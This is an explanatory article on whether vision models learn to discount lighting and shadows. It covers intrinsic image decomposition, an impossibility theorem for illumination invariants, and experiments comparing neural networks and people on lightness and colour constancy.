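# Do Vision Models Learn to See Past Lighting and Shadows?

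## How light and surface mix in an image, and what invariance would mean

A computer vision system is illumination invariant if its results stay the same when the lighting changes but the scene does not. A camera records how much light reaches it from each direction, which depends on both the surface and the light falling on it. A white wall in the shade and a grey wall in the sun can therefore produce the same pixel value. People usually still see the shaded wall as white, an ability psychologists call lightness constancy. Vision models, now mostly neural networks trained on large collections of images, start from the same ambiguous pixel values, and people use them to sort photographs and steer vehicles in all kinds of light. Researchers have therefore asked whether training teaches these models to discount lighting and shadows, and whether they still do so when the light, place or task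 differs from training.

### Reflectance times illumination

Illumination is the light that falls on a surface, with its strength, colour and direction. Reflectance, or albedo, is the fraction of that light which the surface sends back. It belongs to the surface: fresh snow returns most of the light it gets and coal very little, at noon or at dusk. In the simplest model of an image, which Corbi, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Albedo Estimation via Latent Bridge Matching*, take over from Barrow and Tenenbaum, the two multiply at every pixel:

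intensity ≈ reflectance × illumination

A surface of reflectance 0.8 under 100 units of light gives an intensity of 80, and so does a much darker surface of reflectance 0.2 under 400 units. Any reflectance gives the same intensity if the illumination equals 80 divided by that reflectance. A greyscale picture of a million pixels therefore gives a million equations for two million unknowns. As Fan, Yang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting Deep Intrinsic Image Decompositions*, infinitely many pairs of reflectance and illumination satisfy these equations.

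The model is only approximate. It suits matte surfaces, but glossy ones add highlights that shift as the camera moves. Light also bounces from one surface to another, so a red carpet tints a white wall. Corbi and colleagues add a third term, a residual, to account for such effects. This makes the model more accurate, but the terms are harder to separate because each pixel then has three unknowns.

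Methods for separating reflectance from light rely on assumptions about scenes. Fan and colleagues list the usual ones: reflectance comes in patches of roughly constant value, because a scene contains a limited number of materials, and illumination varies smoothly except at cast shadows and abrupt changes of shape. Older methods based on Retinex theory turned these assumptions into a rule that attributes large steps in brightness to the surface and small ones to the light. The rule fails at the border of a sharp shadow on a pavement, where there is a large step in brightness but no change of surface.

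### Shading, shadows and edges

The illumination at a pixel already contains the effects of shape and of obstruction. For a matte surface under one distant lamp, the standard equation, which *Deep Lambertian Networks* (2012) builds into a neural network, is

intensity = albedo × max(n · l, 0)

Here n is the surface normal, an arrow of length one that points straight out from the surface, and l is an arrow that points towards the lamp, with a length equal to the lamp's strength. The product n · l is that strength times the cosine of the angle between the arrows. With an albedo of 0.8 and a lamp of strength 100, a surface that directly faces the lamp gives a value of 80. If the surface is tilted by 60 degrees, the value falls to 40, and at 90 degrees, where the light only grazes the surface, it is 0. Beyond 90 degrees the product is negative, and the equation replaces it with 0.

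Shading is the variation in brightness caused by this change of angle. The part of an object that has turned more than 90 degrees from the light, like the night side of the Moon, is in attached shadow. In a cast shadow, the surface faces the light, but another object, or another part of the same one, blocks it. The equation above leaves out cast shadows because it describes one point at a time, and whether light reaches that point depends on the rest of the scene. Outdoors, neither kind of shadow is black, because the sky and nearby surfaces still light it.

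Real light sources also have width, so near the border of a cast shadow the obstacle blocks only part of the source, and brightness changes gradually across a strip called the penumbra. For the sun, this strip is about a centimetre wide for every metre between the obstacle and the surface, so a kerb casts a crisp shadow while a tall roof casts a blurred one.

Much of computer vision relies on edges, the places where brightness changes abruptly. Pu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *RINDNet*, take up four physical causes that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished:

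- Depth: one surface ends in front of another, as where a house stands against the sky. This is an object edge, or occlusion edge.
- Surface orientation: two surfaces meet at an angle, as where a wall meets the ground.
- Reflectance: the material or its colour changes on a smooth surface, as at the outline of painted lettering.
- Illumination: the light changes, at a shadow, a highlight or a light source. A shadow edge belongs here.

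Pu and colleagues had annotators label the edges in 500 photographs by cause. The overlap between two annotators' labels was lowest for illumination edges (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) and highest for reflectance edges (0.97). About 2% of the edge pixels have more than one label. These figures probably make the task look somewhat easier than it is, because the second annotator checked and added to the first one's labels, and both could see the whole photograph. *ECT* (2023), which describes another network for labeling edges by cause, notes that even people can struggle to identify an edge's cause from a small patch.

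Bell and Freeman (2001), in *Learning local evidence for shading and reflectance*, tested how well small image patches can distinguish shading from paint. Their paper includes a photograph of a rock with graffiti on it, where anyone can tell the paint from the bumps. They trained a classifier on synthetic pictures to label brightness changes as shading or paint from local filter responses alone, then had it rank test images by how much each looked like shape. Its ranking correlated at 0.46 with the average ranking by human subjects, within the range of 0.32 to 0.9 that the subjects reached among themselves. Bell and Freeman still concluded that local evidence is not always enough and that a full solution must also use information from elsewhere in the image. The same is true for shadow edges, even though blur and colour offer some local cues.

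### Three things that go by the name of invariance

A neural network turns an image into successive lists of numbers, called its features or internal representation, and turns the last list into an answer. A claim that a model is invariant to illumination may be about its representation, its answer, or how accurately it recovers the surface. These need separate tests because a model can pass one and fail another.

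All the tests need the same scene under more than one light, which is harder to produce than the image changes needed to test some other kinds of invariance. Software can rotate a picture, but it can't compute from the pixels alone how a room would look with the lamp moved, because the picture lacks the full shape of the room. Researchers usually adjust brightness and contrast instead. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, found that this substitute is limited. Their training method, which gives the network lighting as an explicit signal, improved on standard training when a renderer simulated the light physically. When they used simple brightness and colour adjustments instead, the gain shrank to within the variation between repeated runs.

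Invariance can mean that a network's representation of a scene stays the same when the light changes. One can test this by feeding the network two pictures of a scene under different light and comparing the features, for instance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. *PI-Light* (2026) reports such a comparison for DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that Meta trained without labels. Two pairs of images that differed only in light had similarities of 0.980 and 0.971, while a pair with the same light but one degraded image had 0.898. With only four images, the comparison illustrates the method but establishes little about DINOv2. The raw similarity is also hard to interpret by itself, since even a visibly damaged image scored about 0.90. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the measured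 change a scale by dividing it by the typical distance between unrelated images.

The other common test is a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained to identify the lighting from a frozen network's features. If the classifier succeeds, the features still contain information about the lighting. Zhu and colleagues did this with 100,000 rendered indoor images, half for training the probe and half for testing it. They used a network trained contrastively, which means it learned to give similar features to related views and different features to unrelated ones. The probe's accuracy rose through the first three blocks of the network, then fell by nearly half in the last block. But the features still held a good deal of information about lighting. On a collection of real low-light photographs, a probe on the same kind of network chose the right one of ten lighting types 50.1% of the time.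 Some of that success may come from the scenes themselves, since certain kinds of light go with certain kinds of place.

The two tests can disagree. If relighting shifts the features only slightly but always in the same direction, the similarity is high and a probe can still recover the lighting.

**An unchanged prediction.** This kind of invariance is measured by how often the predicted label changes between lights, or by how much the probabilities assigned to the possible labels change. If the features are exactly the same under both lights, the prediction must be too. But the prediction can also stay the same when the features differ, as Kvinge and colleagues prove in general terms, because the final step of a network can ignore the difference. When the features are only nearly the same, the prediction can still change, because a small difference can push a borderline image across the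 boundary between two labels.

An unchanged prediction may also mean that the model responds to very little. Kvinge and colleagues used rotated images to compare trained networks with untrained networks that had random weights. The random networks had less invariant features but more invariant predictions, because they gave nearly the same answer for every image. This explanation isn't specific to rotation, so a lighting test that reports stability without accuracy could also make an unresponsive model look invariant.

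Lightness constancy proper requires a model to estimate a surface's reflectance correctly, as well as consistently, under different lights. A program that outputs mid-grey for every surface is consistent, but its estimates are nearly always wrong. Testing for correctness requires the true reflectance, which is laborious to obtain. The MIT Intrinsic Images dataset contains 20 objects under 11 lights. As Corbi and colleagues describe, researchers spray-painted the objects grey for a second set of photographs, so that only the light and the objects' shape affected those images. With such data, one can compute the average squared error of a model's estimates. In synthetic scenes the true reflectance is already known, though models trained on them may do worse on photographs.

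For ordinary photographs, the benchmark Intrinsic Images in the Wild relies on human judgements. People compared pairs of points in 5,230 indoor images and judged which had the darker surface, making close to a million judgements in all. The score, called the weighted human disagreement rate, is the share of those judgements that the model's output contradicts, with confident judgements counting for more. It measures agreement with human perception, which is sometimes wrong about surfaces. Psychologists also use the Thouless ratio, which measures where a judgement falls between the raw brightness of the image and the surface's true reflectance.

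In *VISAGE*, Krauß, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) estimate the albedo of a human head from one to five photographs. They note that learned methods often leave the illumination in the albedo, so that a shadow on a cheek, for example, comes out as darker skin. They evaluate both the accuracy of their albedo and its separation from the illumination. A model can also estimate reflectance correctly while its representation changes with the light. If it correctly estimates the light as well, its features must carry information about the light, so it will fail a test for an unchanged representation despite doing what one would want. Zhu and colleagues mention that in many theories of human vision, the visual system similarly estimates the light and then compensates for it.

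### Any two images can show one object

*In search of illumination invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) proves a limit on how good a model could become at this. It defines an invariant as a function that takes a single image and returns the same value for all images of an object, whatever the light. To be useful, an invariant must also be discriminative, meaning it gives different values to at least some different images. The paper shows that no such function exists for matte objects under a distant point source.

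The main step of the proof is to construct a single matte object that looks like image I under lamp s and like image J under lamp l. This can be done for any two images and almost any two lamps. The extended version of *In Search of Illumination Invariants* gives the construction as follows.

1. Write the equation for a matte surface once for each picture. At every pixel, I = ρ (s · n) and J = ρ (l · n), where ρ is the albedo and n the surface normal. The pictures and lamps are fixed, and the object's shape and albedo are free.
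2. Combine the two equations so that the albedo cancels. What remains is (I l − J s) · n = 0, a condition on the tilt of the surface at each pixel. Mathematically it is a first-order linear differential equation for the height of the surface.
3. Solve it along curves that run across the picture. Every point lies on exactly one of these curves, so a choice of heights where the curves enter the picture fixes the height everywhere. Different choices give a whole family of surfaces.
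4. Put the shape back into either equation and solve for the albedo. If some values come out above 1, which is physically impossible, stronger lamps bring them all down in proportion.
5. Choose the starting heights so that no part of the surface turns away from either lamp or blocks another part. The equations in step 1 assume there are no shadows, and this choice makes the assumption true.

For example, if lamp l is at the camera and lamp s is far off to the right, the condition in step 2 gives the surface a slope of −I/J towards the right. If a pixel has intensity 40 in the first picture and 80 in the second, the surface there falls by half a unit for each unit to the right. At a neighbouring pixel with 80 in the first picture and 40 in the second, it falls by two units. If both lamps have strength 100 and the surface has no vertical tilt, the albedo is about 0.89 at both pixels. An evenly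 painted curved sheet can therefore account for the two pixels swapping brightness between the pictures.

An invariant function must give I and J the same value because a single object can produce both. Since I and J can be any two images, the function must give every image the same value, so it cannot tell objects apart.

The theorem requires that the images vary smoothly and contain no completely black pixels, and that the sum of the two lamps' arrows not point straight along the camera's axis. Chen and colleagues first ignore light that bounces between parts of the object. They then extend the result to include bounced light, for continuous functions, by making the paint darker and the lamps stronger until the bounced light becomes negligible. These restrictions do little to weaken the result, because matte surfaces and single lamps are the easy case, and allowing more kinds of light and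 material only enlarges the set of objects that could explain a picture.

The theorem applies to all three senses of invariance, because a network's features, its answer and its reflectance map are all functions of its input image. A program that recovered the reflectance of every matte object from a single image would be a discriminative invariant, so no such program can exist, however much data it is trained on.

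### What the result leaves open

The construction allows arbitrarily odd objects. Given suitably smoothed pictures of a cup and a telephone, it produces a bent, painted sheet that resembles the cup under one lamp and the telephone under another. Such objects hardly ever occur, so a model that treats the two pictures as different objects will be wrong about the sheet but right about practically everything else. The theorem therefore rules out invariance over all possible objects, but not invariance that holds with high probability over the objects and lights that actually occur.

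Chen and colleagues drew this conclusion and looked for a measurement that is statistically insensitive to lighting. They chose the direction of the image gradient, which is the direction in which brightness rises fastest at a pixel. On a flat painted surface, this direction follows the change in paint, wherever the lamp is. On an evenly coloured curved surface, it tends towards the direction of strongest curvature. The gradient's size varies drastically with the lighting, so they warn against relying on ordinary edge detectors, most of which depend on that size.

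They photographed 20 objects under 64 flashes each and collected more than 20 million gradient samples to learn how gradient direction varies. They then applied those statistics to faces. The method had one frontally lit picture of each of 10 people and had to identify them in 440 other pictures under different lighting. It made no errors when the lamp was up to 50 degrees off the camera's axis, and erred on 1.4% of the pictures with lamps between 50 and 77 degrees. Plain image correlation erred on 65.0% of that second group. Only one competitor did better, with no errors, but it used several training pictures of each person to build a model of their face under any light. The test was small, with ten faces in one fixed pose, but statistics from household objects worked on human faces, which suggests that some regularities of light are fairly general.

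Another way around the theorem's limit is to know the object in advance. *Toward Guaranteed Illumination Models for Non-Convex Objects* (2013) tests whether a new picture could show a given matte object, in a fixed pose, under some permitted lighting. The method is guaranteed to accept every picture the object could produce under such lighting and to reject every picture sufficiently different from all of those. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its proof depends on being free to invent an object.

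### When the light differs from training

As with the gradient method, any ability trained models have to discount light depends on regularities, in this case those of their training images, and it may fail where those regularities don't hold. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Zhu and colleagues describe changes in illumination as a frequent cause of such shifts, with systems failing to recognise the same objects in another environment or even at another time of day. The rotation experiments of Kvinge and colleagues suggest that a shift causes only a partial loss of invariance. Networks that had learned to tolerate rotation kept some of that tolerance on unfamiliar images, but Kvinge and colleagues warn that apparent invariance on very different images could again come from mere insensitivity.

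A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not outside it. If all the vans in a collection of photographs stand in evening light and all the lorries in midday sun, a classifier can tell them apart perfectly using only the colour of the light. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection will not reveal the shortcut.

Experiments on lighting involve at least three different shifts, and they do not test the same thing.

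New lighting means light unlike any in the training images, as when a model trained on daylight images has to work at night. The model may fail because it relied on the lighting it was trained on, but it may also fail because the new images hold less information, since darkness adds noise and hides detail.

A test of new combinations pairs objects and lights that the model saw in training, but never together. If the model trained on mugs lit from the left and bowls lit from the right, the test uses mugs lit from the right. Because only the pairing is new, a drop in accuracy is good evidence that the model's recognition of the object depended on its lighting.

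When the place or camera is new, the light changes along with the buildings, the road surface, the weather and the way the sensor turns light into numbers. This is the shift people face when they deploy a system, and it is the hardest to interpret. A model may lose accuracy in a new city because the sun is lower there or because the pavement is a different grey, and no one can tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

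## A network trained to separate reflectance from light

Chen and colleagues proved that no program can recover the reflectance of every possible object from a single image, but a network might still recover reflectance in scenes like the ones it was trained on. In *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a network on computer-rendered rooms, where the true reflectance of every pixel is known. They then gave the network and nine people the same task, and removed possible clues to the lighting a few at a time to find out which ones each relied on.

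### Matching two greys

Each picture showed two walls, a floor and 14 matte objects with simple geometric shapes. Two of the objects were cubes with a small grey patch on top. The reference cube sat in the shadow of a large sphere, lit only by weak ambient light from all sides. The match cube stood in the open, under a lamp outside the picture. Observers turned a mouse wheel to change the reflectance of the match patch until it looked the same shade of grey as the reference patch. The lamp had five settings, from off to bright, and the reference patch had a reflectance of 0.20, 0.40 or 0.60.

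Because both lights appear in one picture, adjusting to the overall brightness does not solve the task. Observers had to judge how much light fell on each cube, or use some cue that doesn't depend on the light. Flachot and colleagues wanted quick visual matches rather than reasoned ones, so observers knew that speed counted as well as accuracy. Each match took about seven seconds. Flachot and colleagues excluded two of the nine observers from the analysis. One had poor constancy in every condition and may have misunderstood the task. The other was the first author, who had practised a great deal and did unusually well in some conditions.

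To score the matches, Flachot and colleagues used the Thouless ratio. Suppose the reference patch has a reflectance of 0.40 and the match patch receives twice as much light. An observer with perfect constancy sets the match patch to 0.40. An observer who merely makes the two patches equally bright in the picture sets it to 0.20. The ratio measures where the actual setting falls between these two:

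τ = (log r_m − log r_0) / (log r_1 − log r_0)

Here r_1 is the true reflectance of the reference patch, r_m is the observer's setting, and r_0 is the setting that matches only luminance, the light that reaches the eye from the patch. This last setting equals r_1 times the light on the reference patch, divided by the light on the match patch. A score of 1 means perfect constancy and 0 means none. In the example, a setting of 0.30 scores log 1.5 / log 2, or about 0.58. The score is more than a half, even though 0.30 is halfway between 0.20 and 0.40, because the formula uses logarithms to account for perceived lightness rising more slowly than physical reflectance.

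Flachot and colleagues calculated the ratio from all five lamp settings together. If an observer's ratio is constant, plotting the logarithm of the observer's setting against the logarithm of the light gives a straight line with a slope of τ − 1. At a ratio of 0.58, each doubling of the light lowers the setting by about a quarter, from 0.40 to 0.30 and then to about 0.22. The observers' settings followed these lines closely.

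A ratio calculated from the slope measures how steady the matches are when the light changes. It does not measure whether they are correct, so an observer who always chose mid-grey would score a perfect 1. The network's reflectance estimates therefore need a separate check for accuracy.

### What the network learned from

Flachot and colleagues rendered 121,000 training scenes in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Each scene contained 17 shapes with random sizes, positions and surface patterns, under one ambient light and one directional light. They used each picture's red, green and blue channels as three separate greyscale images.

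The network was a U-Net, which condenses an image into features and then expands them into a new image of the same size. This one had two outputs, a map of reflectance and a map of illumination. Training penalised errors in each map and any mismatch between the original image and the product of the two maps. Errors in reflectance counted four times as much as errors in illumination or the mismatch.

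On new scenes of the same kind, the network's reflectance estimates had a median error of 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its reflectance maps were largely free of shading and shadows. Retinex and two other classic models of human lightness and brightness perception did worse than a simple rescaling of the pixel values. Flachot and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because researchers developed these models for flat, simple patterns.

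For the matching task, Flachot and colleagues gave the network the same pictures that people saw. They defined the network's match as the reflectance the match patch had when the network's map gave both patches the same value. They tested three copies of the network, each trained from a different random start.

### People used contrast and the network used shadows

In unaltered pictures, the seven remaining observers had an average Thouless ratio of 0.32. In the example above, this corresponds to a setting of about 0.25, closer to matching the brightness than to matching the paint. The network averaged 0.79, equivalent to a setting of about 0.35. Flachot and colleagues give the human average as 0.38 when comparing it with the network's, but the gap is large with either figure. Weak constancy is common in such artificial scenes, and the flat display and simple lighting may have lowered the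 human scores further.

Local contrast, the ratio of a patch's brightness to that of the surface right around it, could support constancy. The same light falls on both, so the ratio stays the same when the light changes. Flachot and colleagues made this cue useless by changing the match cube's paint so that its top face was always as bright, on average, as the reference cube's. Anyone who matched contrast in these pictures would therefore match luminance.

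Flachot and colleagues removed the other cues by replacing parts of each picture with the same parts from a version in which the lamp was off, then rescaling these to keep the same average brightness. The table gives average Thouless ratios where they state them, and describes the results that they only plot.

| Condition | What changed in the picture | People | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | 0.32 | 0.79 |
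| Contrast | Both cube tops equally bright | 0.09 | No significant change |
| Shading | The 14 objects shown without the lamp's effects | Little change | Lower |
| Shadows | The floor shown without the lamp's effects | Little change | Much lower |
| Shading and shadows | The objects and the floor both shown without them | Slightly lower | Much lower |
| No cue | Everything except the two patches shown without them | 0.04 | Much lower |

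People lost most of their constancy when contrast became useless, and hardly any when the shadows on the floor disappeared. Several said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the shadows were sometimes missing. Their matches must also have depended on the raw brightness of the patches, because an observer who matched only contrast would score 1 in the normal condition, and people scored 0.32.

The network did about as well without useful contrast as with it. Comparing three training runs could have missed a modest drop, but not one as large as the drop in humans. The network did much worse without the shadows on the floor. In an earlier conference abstract on the same line of work, *Deep learning models for lightness constancy can exploit both natural lighting cues* (Flachot, Patel and colleagues, 2024), removing those shadows halved the network's constancy.

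A possible objection to this comparison is that the network may have done badly on the pictures without shadows partly because its training included no pictures like them. A room where a lamp lights the cubes but leaves no shadows on the floor is physically impossible, while a room with repainted cubes is still possible.

The network's illumination maps suggest that the strangeness of the altered pictures doesn't fully explain its mistake. In unaltered pictures, the network correctly assigned less light to the cube in the sphere's shadow. With the floor shadows removed, it assigned the two cubes about the same light and so attributed the brighter patch to lighter paint, as one would expect if it had been using the shadow to work out the light. This also means that the network had learned to connect the sphere with a shadow some distance away, which a rule based only on the patch and its immediate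 surroundings cannot do.

### How far the difference goes

The network's strategy may come largely from its training scenes, which had sharp shadows, matte surfaces and only two light sources. These conditions made shadows a more reliable guide than they are in most real rooms. Flachot and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred shadows or more complicated lighting might rely more on contrast, as people do, but they haven't tested this. They also point out that the network learned from the correct reflectance of every pixel, which children never receive, and that human vision uses contrast for many other purposes, such as recognising shapes.

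A closely related network does respond to contrast in simpler pictures. *A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy is susceptible to lightness illusions* (Patel, Flachot and colleagues, 2025) tested a network, also trained on rendered geometric objects, on classic illusions. These included simultaneous contrast, in which a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. The network made the same kinds of error as people on most of the illusions, but not on White's illusion or the checkerboard illusion. Perhaps such networks use shadows when they are present and contrast when a picture has few other cues.

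Earlier work by the same group had mixed results on how well such networks generalize to new images. In *An Intrinsic Image Network with Properties of Human Lightness Perception*, Murray, Brainard and colleagues found about as much constancy in a reflectance network as in people. In *An intrinsic image network evaluated as a model of human lightness perception* (2023), they trained a standard network on simple geometric scenes. It did well on small variations of those scenes but failed a lightness matching task with unfamiliar pictures. The 2026 network had an easier test in this respect, because Flachot and colleagues drew its unaltered test scenes from the same distribution as its training scenes. Its score of 0.79 therefore measures performance on new pictures of a familiar kind.

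### Grain that gives away the light

Flachot and colleagues rendered their scenes with EEVEE, a fast Blender renderer that produces clean images. Most large collections of rendered training images come from ray tracers, which follow random paths of light between the camera and the lamps. This makes the images more realistic, but shadowed spots look grainier because fewer paths from them reach a lamp, which leaves the renderer less to average over.

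This grain can reveal a patch's reflectance. If two patches are equally bright in the picture but one is grainier, the grainier one is probably in dimmer light, so its paint must be lighter. A network could learn this rule from the patches' pixels alone, without understanding lamps, objects or shadows. The rule would fail on photographs, where most of the grain depends on how much light reaches the camera's sensor. Two equally bright patches in a photograph are therefore about equally grainy, whatever light falls on them.

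To test whether a network would learn this shortcut, Flachot and colleagues rendered new training and test images with Cycles, Blender's ray tracer. They used 128 samples per pixel, few enough to leave visible grain in the shadows. Networks trained on these images had almost perfect constancy, with an average Thouless ratio of 0.97 in the normal condition. The ratio was 1.01 without contrast and 0.95 without the shadows on the floor, whose removal had greatly reduced the earlier network's constancy. It was 0.87 without shading on the objects and 0.78 without either shading or shadows. In these edited images, the two cubes kept their original pixels, including the grain.

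In the no-cue condition, the ratio was 0.07, which is significantly above zero, and Flachot and colleagues stress that only the grain could have helped there. That is still very little constancy, hardly more than the 0.04 that people showed without cues in the clean pictures. The change in the other conditions is better evidence that the networks used the grain, because networks of the same design stopped depending on floor shadows once grain was available. The grain didn't help people, whose averages on the ray-traced pictures were 0.29 in the normal condition and 0.00 without cues, slightly lower than on the clean ones.

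The 2024 abstract also reports a test across renderers. Networks trained on ray-traced images did best on ray-traced test images and worst on clean ones, while networks trained on clean images did about equally well on both. Someone who trained and tested with the same ray tracer would not see the lower score on clean images.

For this reason, Flachot and colleagues advise researchers to avoid ray tracing when they train such models, or to mix ray-traced images with clean ones. Software that removes the grain may also help. They also recommend using a control condition with any renderer, like their no-cue pictures, in which a model should be unable to score well. If it does score well, the pictures contain a hidden cue.

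### Constancy when the light changes colour

Real light also varies in colour, from blue skylight to a yellow evening sun. Colour constancy is the ability to judge a surface's colour correctly despite these changes. In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) treated this as a classification problem. Given a rendered picture of an object floating in a simple room, the network has to identify which of 1,600 standard paint samples, known as Munsell chips, covers the object. The pictures use 279 natural lights, based on standard daylight and on measurements in forests. These lights often shifted an object's colour by more than the difference between neighbouring chips, so a network that simply matched pixel colours to chips would often be wrong.

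In the main test, Flachot and colleagues used four lights that had not appeared in training: yellow and blue, which fall within the range of natural daylight, and red and green, which do not. All four were equally far from neutral white. The main network, a small one called DeepCC, typically chose the correct chip in 80% of pictures. A second network with the same design was trained under a single white light. It reached 86% on new pictures under that light, but its median accuracy under the four coloured lights was zero. The two networks differed only in the lighting of their training images, so the variety of lights must have produced DeepCC's constancy.

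The colour constancy score, much like the Thouless ratio, is 1 when the network picks the right chip and 0 when its error is as large as the colour shift caused by the light. DeepCC averaged 0.86 under the yellow light and 0.64 under the red one, which differed most from the lights in its training. As in the rotation experiments of Kvinge and colleagues, the network lost some but not all of its invariance under the unfamiliar condition. The red light was only moderately unfamiliar, so a less familiar light might have lowered the score further.

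DeepCC did better than the usual correction method in computer vision, which estimates the colour of the light and divides it out of the whole picture. Even when Flachot and colleagues gave this method the true colour of the light, its median score was 0.65, compared with 1.0 for DeepCC. A single correction for the whole picture doesn't account for light that bounces off the walls and reaches the object from some directions more than others.

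The back wall of the room had six coloured patches whose paint never changed. When Flachot and colleagues removed them, DeepCC's median score fell from 1.0 to about 0.6. When they instead coloured the patches as if under white light and left the rest of the room's lighting unchanged, the score fell to about 0.2. The patches were an important cue for DeepCC, but how much it relied on them depended partly on chance in training. Without them, one copy of the network lost 20 percentage points of accuracy and another lost 60. Four other networks, including the widely used ResNet-50, kept a median score of 1.0 when the patches were missing or wrongly coloured.

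All five designs failed when Flachot and colleagues cut out the object and pasted it into a room under white light. Median scores fell below zero, and DeepCC did no better than the network trained under one light. The surroundings no longer indicated the light on the object, so people would presumably fail too. The result also bears on the ray-tracing problem, because Mitsuba, the renderer used here, leaves similar grain. The pasted object kept its grain, but the networks still could not recover its colour. A misleading background might have overridden a weak cue, but the grain is very unlikely to have been the networks' main cue.

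### Learning constancy without the answers

DeepCC learned from pictures labelled with the correct chip. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy*, Ernst, López and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network could learn colour constancy without such labels, as infants have to. They rendered cubes in 50 evenly spaced hues on a grey floor, surrounded by eight spotlights. From one frame to the next, each spotlight randomly switched on or off and took one of seven colours, many of them far stronger than any in natural daylight. Instead of labels, they used contrastive training with successive frames as the related views, which showed the same cube under different light.

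Ernst and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the cube from the frozen network's features. The probe did significantly better than a linear classifier trained directly on the pixels. It also did better than a probe on a network trained only with artificial changes in brightness, contrast and colour, which fits the finding of Zhu and colleagues that such adjustments are a poor substitute for real changes of light. A network of the same design trained with labels did worse too. Ernst and colleagues are not sure why, but say the training settings may be the reason. Unlike the colour experiments of 2022, the tests used the same 50 cubes and the same random lighting scheme as the training, so they don't show how well the network would work under a new kind of light.

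The features still carried information about the lighting. A second linear classifier could identify the colours of the spotlights from them more than half the time, against 12.5% by chance, although its accuracy fell from layer to layer. Ernst and colleagues argue that the network needs this information to discount the light. They suspect that much of it comes from the grey floor. When they trained a linear classifier directly on the pixels, it gave strong weight to differences in colour along the line where the cube meets the floor. For example, if the cube's lower edge is redder than the floor next to it, the cube is probably red.

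The floor thus provides the kind of local contrast that people relied on in the lightness study. But Ernst and colleagues did not remove the floor or change its colour, so it is only a guess that the trained network depends on it.

Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, did test a network's use of local surroundings, and their network behaved much more like people. It estimates the reflectance colour of each pixel, and they adapted it to two virtual-reality scenes, an office and a landscape, under five coloured lights. Twenty people had already done the same task, picking out a grey lizard from five differently coloured ones. With all cues present, the people and the network both had high constancy. Both did worse when the lizards sat on a leaf whose apparent colour didn't change with the light, and when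 altered objects or surfaces shifted the average colour of the scene against the colour of the light.

This result conflicts with the idea that trained networks ignore local contrast. In the lightness study, the two patches were under different amounts of light, and a cast shadow marked the difference. In the virtual-reality scenes, the question was what colour the light was, and a shadow's position gives little information about that. Comparing an object's colour with the colours around it is therefore more useful for a network trained on such scenes. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two experiments differ in several other ways, including the pictures used for training.

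### Only rendered scenes

The 2026 lightness study and all three colour studies tested their networks only on rendered images. Flachot and colleagues explained why in 2022. Training such a network from scratch takes a very large number of pictures with known surfaces and lights, and collections of carefully calibrated photographs rarely exceed a thousand. ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, has millions of photographs, but they come from uncalibrated cameras that have probably already corrected for the colour of the light.

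That explains why researchers train on rendered scenes, but a test needs far fewer pictures. The MIT photographs of grey-painted objects, for instance, come with measured reflectance. Such a test would matter most for networks trained on ray-traced images. Flachot and colleagues warn that these reflectance networks may do worse on natural images, which lack the grain they learned from. Ernst and colleagues also used Cycles, at 64 samples per pixel. They ran its noise-removal software but did not check whether any grain remained that a network could use.

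## Telling shadow edges from object edges

Flachot and colleagues' lightness network could use the shadows on the floor only because it treated them as changes in light, not paint. This distinction is harder to make in photographs, which contain more kinds of surfaces and edges than a rendered room. In *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues*, DiMattina, Burnham and colleagues (2022) measured how well shadow edges can be told from surface borders using only a small greyscale patch of a photograph.

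### What a small grey patch reveals

Four people traced the most noticeable shadows in 47 photographs of natural and man-made scenes. DiMattina and colleagues then cut out 40-by-40-pixel patches centred on the traced edges, each about 5% of the photograph's width, and removed the colour. They kept a patch only if a single edge divided it into two parts of similar size. This excluded corners and places where several edges meet, so the results apply to fairly clean edges.

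For comparison, DiMattina and colleagues used patches with surface boundaries. Most of these were object edges, though a few were places where two materials meet on the ground, such as grass and pavement. One set came from 100 photographs, nearly all of them different from the 47 with traced shadows. A classifier might do well on this set partly by detecting differences between the two groups of photographs, so they also traced boundaries in 20 of the shadow photographs. They tested each classifier on photographs not used in its training, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

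The simplest classifier used only contrast. One common measure, Michelson contrast, is the difference in brightness between the two sides of an edge divided by their sum. At a shadow edge on an evenly painted surface, the reflectance cancels out. If the direct light has strength S and the ambient light, which also reaches the shadow, has strength A, then

contrast = S / (S + 2A)

When direct light is three times as strong as ambient light, the contrast across a shadow edge is 3/5, or 0.6, on both white and black paint. A visible shadow edge must have some contrast, and ambient light keeps that contrast well below 1. Contrast at object edges varies more widely. It can be zero if two surfaces happen to be equally bright, or close to 1 if a black coat is seen against a sunlit white wall.

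The photographs fit this account. The median contrast was 0.51 for shadow edges, so the lit side was typically about three times as bright as the dark side. The medians were 0.30 and 0.33 for the two sets of surface boundaries, but both the faintest and the strongest edges were surface boundaries. A classifier using Michelson contrast and a second contrast measure, based on the spread of pixel values, was right a little over two thirds of the time.

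The next classifier used a bank of 72 Gabor filters, which are small striped templates that respond strongly where the image has an edge or stripe of matching width and orientation. They are a standard model of cells in the first visual area of the brain. The filters were fixed in advance. The classifier set negative responses to zero, kept the strongest response in each neighbourhood, and learned only how much weight to give each remaining response. It could therefore use the sharpness of an edge, because sharp edges activate the narrow filters while blurred edges activate mostly the wide ones.

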